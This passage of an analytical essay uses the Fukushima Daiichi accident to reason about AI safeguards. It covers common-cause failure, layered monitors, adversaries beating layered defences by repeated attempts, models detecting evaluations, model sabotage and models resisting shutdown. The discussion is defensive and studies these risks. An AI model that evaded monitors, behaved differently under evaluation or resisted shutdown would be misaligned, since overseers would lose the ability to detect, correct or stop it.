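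OpenAI then paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October while it looked for the cause. It added blocks at two independent layers, so that a mistake in one would not reopen the same route. The reported harm was small, and the company could have closed the gap and carried on. TEPCO had responded in that narrower way to the floods at Blayais and Madras.

The longest delay was between noticing the problem and stopping the job. Under the procedure OpenAI described in August, staff had 30 minutes to confirm that an urgent alert was false and were otherwise expected to pause the activity. If this alert was in the most urgent category, the job ran about two hours too long. The automatic pause in the September guidelines would not have helped, because it applies when nobody acknowledges an alert, and someone responded to this one within three minutes.

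OpenAI has since changed this step so that the system automatically stops the job and calls the security team if monitoring detects that a research model has reached the internet. A central control system can also halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order, even if researchers have not built a stop function into their own programs. This does not shorten the time people take to decide whether to give the order.

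The same system halts the output of frontier research models if the control system becomes unavailable. Stopping is usually the safe state for a research model, but a default that designers consider safe can do harm, as it did with the isolation valves at Unit 1. OpenAI expects AI models to do most of its security work soon, so before relying on an automatic halt, its engineers should check that the halt would not also switch off the models that monitor the others.

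## Judging how far the comparison with AI holds

The comparison rests on the claim that if developers have tested several safeguards only within one range of capabilities, a model outside that range may defeat them all at once, however many there are. Fukushima Daiichi shows that a single event beyond the design basis can defeat several layers of protection, but it doesn't show how likely AI safeguards are to fail in this way.

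People who invoke the accident often have more in mind, and each of these further claims needs its own evidence from AI:

- A model will exceed the tested envelope before its developers notice.
- Its abilities will then defeat every safeguard, not just some of them.
- Nobody will be able to contain or repair the damage.

A rough formula keeps the three apart:

chance of lasting harm = u × j × (1 − r)

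Here u is the chance that a model exceeds the envelope unnoticed, j is the chance that all the safeguards then fail together, and r is the chance that people recover in time. The numbers below are invented.

| View | u | j | r | Chance of lasting harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimist | 5% | 20% | 90% | 0.1% |
| Optimist about everything except recovery | 5% | 20% | 10% | 0.9% |
| Pessimist | 50% | 80% | 10% | 36% |

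Two people can agree about everything that happened at Fukushima Daiichi and still reach estimates for AI that differ by a factor of 360. Asking which of the three numbers they disagree about is therefore more useful than asking whether AI is "like" nuclear power.

### What others have taken from nuclear power

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear technology. Many concern weapons, treaties or rivalry between states. A newer group deals with safety regulation within a country, and comparisons with a power-plant accident belong in that group. Critics of the analogy object that AI has uses throughout the economy, that software is hard to detect and inspect, that private companies lead AI development, and that people disagree about AI's risks.

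Those objections are strong reasons not to copy nuclear treaties or inspections, but they are weaker against the claim about shared causes, which does not depend on who owns a system or how many uses it has. Hatz argues that an analogy can supply concepts and warnings even when two fields differ greatly. "Common-cause failure" is such a concept, though it can only help a reviewer know what to look for.

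*Catastrophic Liability* (2025) calls nuclear energy the most direct parallel to frontier AI among the industries it examines, because of the scale of possible harm. It argues that rules should reward companies for engaging with emerging risks, not for following predetermined procedures. TEPCO's history fits this well, since its power supplies met the single-failure rule but still shared a weakness.

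Ee and colleagues used the Fukushima flood to explain why layers of defense must be independent, but advised AI developers to take most of their methods from cybersecurity. They noted that nuclear plants follow a few well-understood designs and that their accidents tend to unfold in a standard way, whereas software can fail in many more ways.

### The case for combining partial safeguards

Neel Nanda, who works at Google DeepMind on interpretability (the attempt to understand a model from its internal workings), once believed that this research offered a realistic path to highly reliable safeguards. In the personal essay *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI* (2025), Nanda gives up that hope but still supports the research, arguing that interpretability can add "a valuable source of de-correlated signal" to a portfolio of imperfect methods. This means that it may reveal some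 problems that other methods miss.

A weaker safeguard can help more than a stronger one if it fails in different cases from the safeguard already in place. Suppose a monitor catches 80% of dangerous actions. A second monitor also catches 80%, but it is so similar to the first that it catches only a tenth of what the first one misses, so together they miss 18%. Replacing the second monitor with a test of the model's internal activity that catches only 50%, but independently of the first monitor, would reduce the misses to 10%.

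OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* makes a similar argument for layers. It cites aerospace and nuclear power as models and describes layering defences so that "all of them would need to fail" for an incident to occur. That is reassuring only if the layers have different weaknesses. OpenAI does say that each safeguard has its own strengths and gaps, and that it tests safeguards separately and together.

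The optimists also think a model is unlikely to go far beyond the conditions its safeguards were designed for without warning. OpenAI once expected advanced AI to arrive in a single leap, so it treated early systems such as GPT-2 with great caution. It now expects a series of increasingly useful systems, with developers learning from each one how to make the next safer.

Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, set out Google DeepMind's version of this view in more detail. They assume "approximate continuity": general abilities rise fairly smoothly as developers add computing power, data and research effort. Safeguards then have to withstand only the abilities that could plausibly arise over the next few increases in scale, and developers can correct mistaken assumptions along the way. The less predictable progress is, the wider the safety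 margin has to be. Shah and colleagues can accept a sudden gain if it meets three conditions:

- It is not too large, so a model does not go from incapable to reliable at a task in one step.
- Such surprises are rare enough for developers to deal with them at reasonable cost.
- It affects a narrow ability, so that the model's other weaknesses still limit what it can do.

They read the evidence as showing that sudden gains on single tasks occur, but that performance almost never goes from chance level to above 90% in one increase in scale. They also have two lines of defence against a model with bad goals. Training is meant to prevent such goals, and access controls and monitoring are meant to limit the harm if training fails.

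Small failures can serve as warnings. In July 2026 OpenAI described how it had paused internal use of a model built for long tasks after incidents with it. The company turned the failures into new tests and began to judge whole sequences of actions instead of single ones. Models that did better on these tests also behaved more safely in real use. This is good evidence that developers can learn from incidents, but tests built from past failures, like a list of past tsunamis, can miss what has not happened yet.

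### Why the accident may understate the danger

Shah and colleagues define continuity relative to the resources that go into AI, not to calendar time. They cite growth in training compute of about four times a year, and efficiency gains equivalent to doubling compute every eight months. Together these multiply effective compute by about 11 each year, so a company that tests after every fourfold increase would test roughly every seven months. If AI systems took over much of the research and sped this growth up tenfold, the tests would come every three weeks. The gain in ability between tests would be no larger, but staff would have only three weeks to find a weakness, repair it and check the repair. Shah and colleagues consider such an acceleration plausible and expect AI to do much of the safety work if it happens.

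A gain confined to one ability is usually tolerable, but not if several safeguards depend on that ability being limited. Claude Mythos Preview's lead over the trend, for example, was in exploiting software flaws, the ability that sandboxes and network barriers have to withstand.

Tests may also misjudge the limits of what an AI system's safeguards can handle. Nanda writes that models can already detect when they are being evaluated, which could lead developers to overestimate those safeguards. Inspectors of a diesel generator don't face this problem, because seawater does the same damage whether or not the generator is being tested.

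The sharpest disagreement is over whether people could recover from an AI failure. The forum post *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine* argues that if an AI is much smarter than its developers, they may lose control of it before they can fix their mistakes. Fukushima Daiichi was terrible for the people it displaced, but the authorities were still able to investigate, pay compensation and write stricter rules. If an AI failure left no one able to respond in these ways, the comparison would understate its severity.

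*Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) takes the opposite position, that humanity can survive a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than people) even if its goals conflict with ours. The essay deliberately states its theses without caveats.

The defenders of partial safeguards make their case mainly for the models that come before superintelligence. Shah and colleagues leave new risks from superintelligence to later work. Nanda thinks no current line of research is likely to produce highly reliable safeguards against superintelligence ("highly reliable" might mean a 99.9% chance of preventing a catastrophe). In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, Nanda said that getting the early stages right could make developers fairly confident that a system was not sabotaging them.

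### A wave does not respond to defences

The flood entered whatever openings it reached, whereas a hostile user, or a model with goals of its own, might search for them. Ee and colleagues give active adversaries as one reason for preferring cybersecurity as a guide. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) criticises the "Swiss cheese" picture of safety on related grounds. Each layer is a slice with holes, and an accident happens when the holes line up. This picture treats failures as random, but an adversary chooses where to attack.

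If three independent layers each let through 10% of attempts, a single random fault has a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting past all three. Someone who makes 1,000 different attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

But repeated attempts also leave traces. If monitoring catches 1% of attempts and the first detection stops further attempts, the chance of a success before then falls to about 9%. If monitoring catches 10%, the chance is about 1%. This gives some support to another thesis of *Six Thoughts On AI Safety*, that detection matters more than prevention. The argument fails if one attempt is enough, or if the adversary knows which attempts will go unnoticed.

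So an adversary makes j larger than we would estimate from the nuclear case, while good monitoring can reduce it. Developers have another advantage over TEPCO, which could not change the sea. They train the model and choose its tools, so they can leave out any ability or connection it does not need. *Unsafe at any AUC* recommends this kind of design, which removes a hazard instead of guarding against it, and finds that AI research neglects it. For the electrical rooms at Fukushima, the equivalent would have been to leave the bluff uncut.

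### Tsunamis leave deposits

An ability that no model has yet shown leaves no evidence comparable to the sand left by past tsunamis, so u is much harder to estimate for AI. The difference is smaller in practice, because experts were still arguing about the sand near Fukushima in 2011.

AI developers have a partial substitute in forecasts from smaller models. Shah and colleagues cite work that predicted scores on broad benchmarks across a tenfold increase in computing power, with errors of up to 20 percentage points. With an error that large, a model forecast to score 60% could score anywhere from 40% to 80%. Such forecasts are useful for planning but too imprecise to show that a model will stay below a dangerous threshold, and a broad score may hide a jump in one ability.

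More testing cannot fill the gap. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, give one failure in a million demands as an example of the reliability a critical system might need. To be 95% confident of that from tests alone, a developer would need about three million consecutive tests without a failure, and the result would hold only if later demands resembled the tests. In other industries, engineers supplement tests with an understanding of how a system works inside. Bloomfield and Rushby consider this infeasible for AI at present, so they would surround the AI with simpler guards, some of which engineers can verify by conventional means.

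They also class Fukushima as a system failure, which is caused more by interactions among a system's parts than by a broken component. They think such failures often result from drawing the system's boundary too narrowly. For an AI model, the boundary should probably include the staff who read the alerts and the other models that monitor it.

### A diesel room can be tested with water

An operator can test a watertight door against real water at the depth it expects, but AI developers have to use a stand-in for abilities that do not exist yet. In one such stand-in, weak-to-strong generalisation, a weaker model supervises a stronger one. The weaker model represents people and the stronger one represents some future system. As Dung and Mai recount, Burns and colleagues found that the stronger model could outperform its supervisor, though not on every task. The result is encouraging, but researchers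 can score such an experiment only because they know the right answers, and they often would not know them when testing a model far beyond human ability.

AI safeguards are easier to test than a power station's. An operator can't flood a working plant to see what fails, but a developer can attack a copy of its safeguards thousands of times, changing one condition at a time. Shah and colleagues recommend that different people build and attack the safeguards, so that the two groups are less likely to share blind spots. On balance, developers can learn more than TEPCO could about failures within the design envelope, but less about failures outside it.

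### A plant stands for 40 years

TEPCO ran Unit 1 for 40 years at a ground level it had chosen in the 1960s. AI companies replace their models within months and can revise the safeguards each time. A mistake therefore need not last for decades, which is one of the strongest points in the optimists' favour. Dung and Mai add that developers could keep other alignment methods in reserve and switch to them if, for example, models began to resist being shut down.

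But evidence about one model goes out of date when the next one arrives. OpenAI calls insights from earlier models "useful but not definitive". If each new model had a 1% chance of exceeding its safeguards without anyone noticing, the chance that at least one of 40 models would do so, over ten years at four models a year, is 33%.

Replacing a model does not necessarily change the assumption behind its safeguards. Successive models, and the models that monitor them, may have been trained on similar data with similar methods, which is one possible shared cause of failure. Similarly, TEPCO added three air-cooled generators in the 1990s but still put the switchgear for two of them in a basement.

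### Developers can stop, delay or restrict a system

Ee and colleagues, following the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, point out that defence in depth suits nuclear plants partly because operators can put a plant into a safe state by shutting it down. Fukushima Daiichi fits this point poorly, because decay heat kept its reactors dangerous after they shut down. A halted AI model has no equivalent of decay heat. In this respect r could be higher for AI than for a reactor, as long as the developer controls every copy of the model and stops them all before they do serious harm.

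TEPCO also couldn't delay the tsunami, whereas an AI developer can delay training a more capable model until its safeguards are ready. OpenAI mentions other possible restrictions, such as limiting a risky model to trusted users or releasing tools the AI has produced instead of the AI itself.

Developers may not use these options even when they have them. The steam-engine post describes a developer that knows how to make its system safe but skips the work for fear that a competitor will get there first. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, explains that companies have this incentive because the one that slows down bears the loss, while everyone shares the benefit. Mengesha also cites experiments in which groups had to contribute money to avoid crossing a climate threshold. When the players did not know where the threshold was, cooperation collapsed, even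 among those who wanted it to succeed. AI companies are similarly uncertain about their own thresholds.

Mengesha mainly criticizes company policies for concentrating on prevention and giving little attention to how companies and governments would act together if prevention failed. The nuclear industry has a standard international vocabulary for incidents, so people in different countries can quickly understand an alert. AI incidents are harder to classify, and Mengesha doubts that institutions can build the same capacity by trial and error, because the harm may be more severe and the time to respond shorter.

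The proposed remedy is a public registry of scenarios. AI developers, cloud providers, operators of critical infrastructure and government agencies would each state in advance what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. Nobody has tried this for AI, and written plans can fail, as the emergency manuals at Fukushima Daiichi did. But reviewers could compare the plans before an emergency and see, for instance, whether several companies were relying on the same cloud provider to shut their models down.
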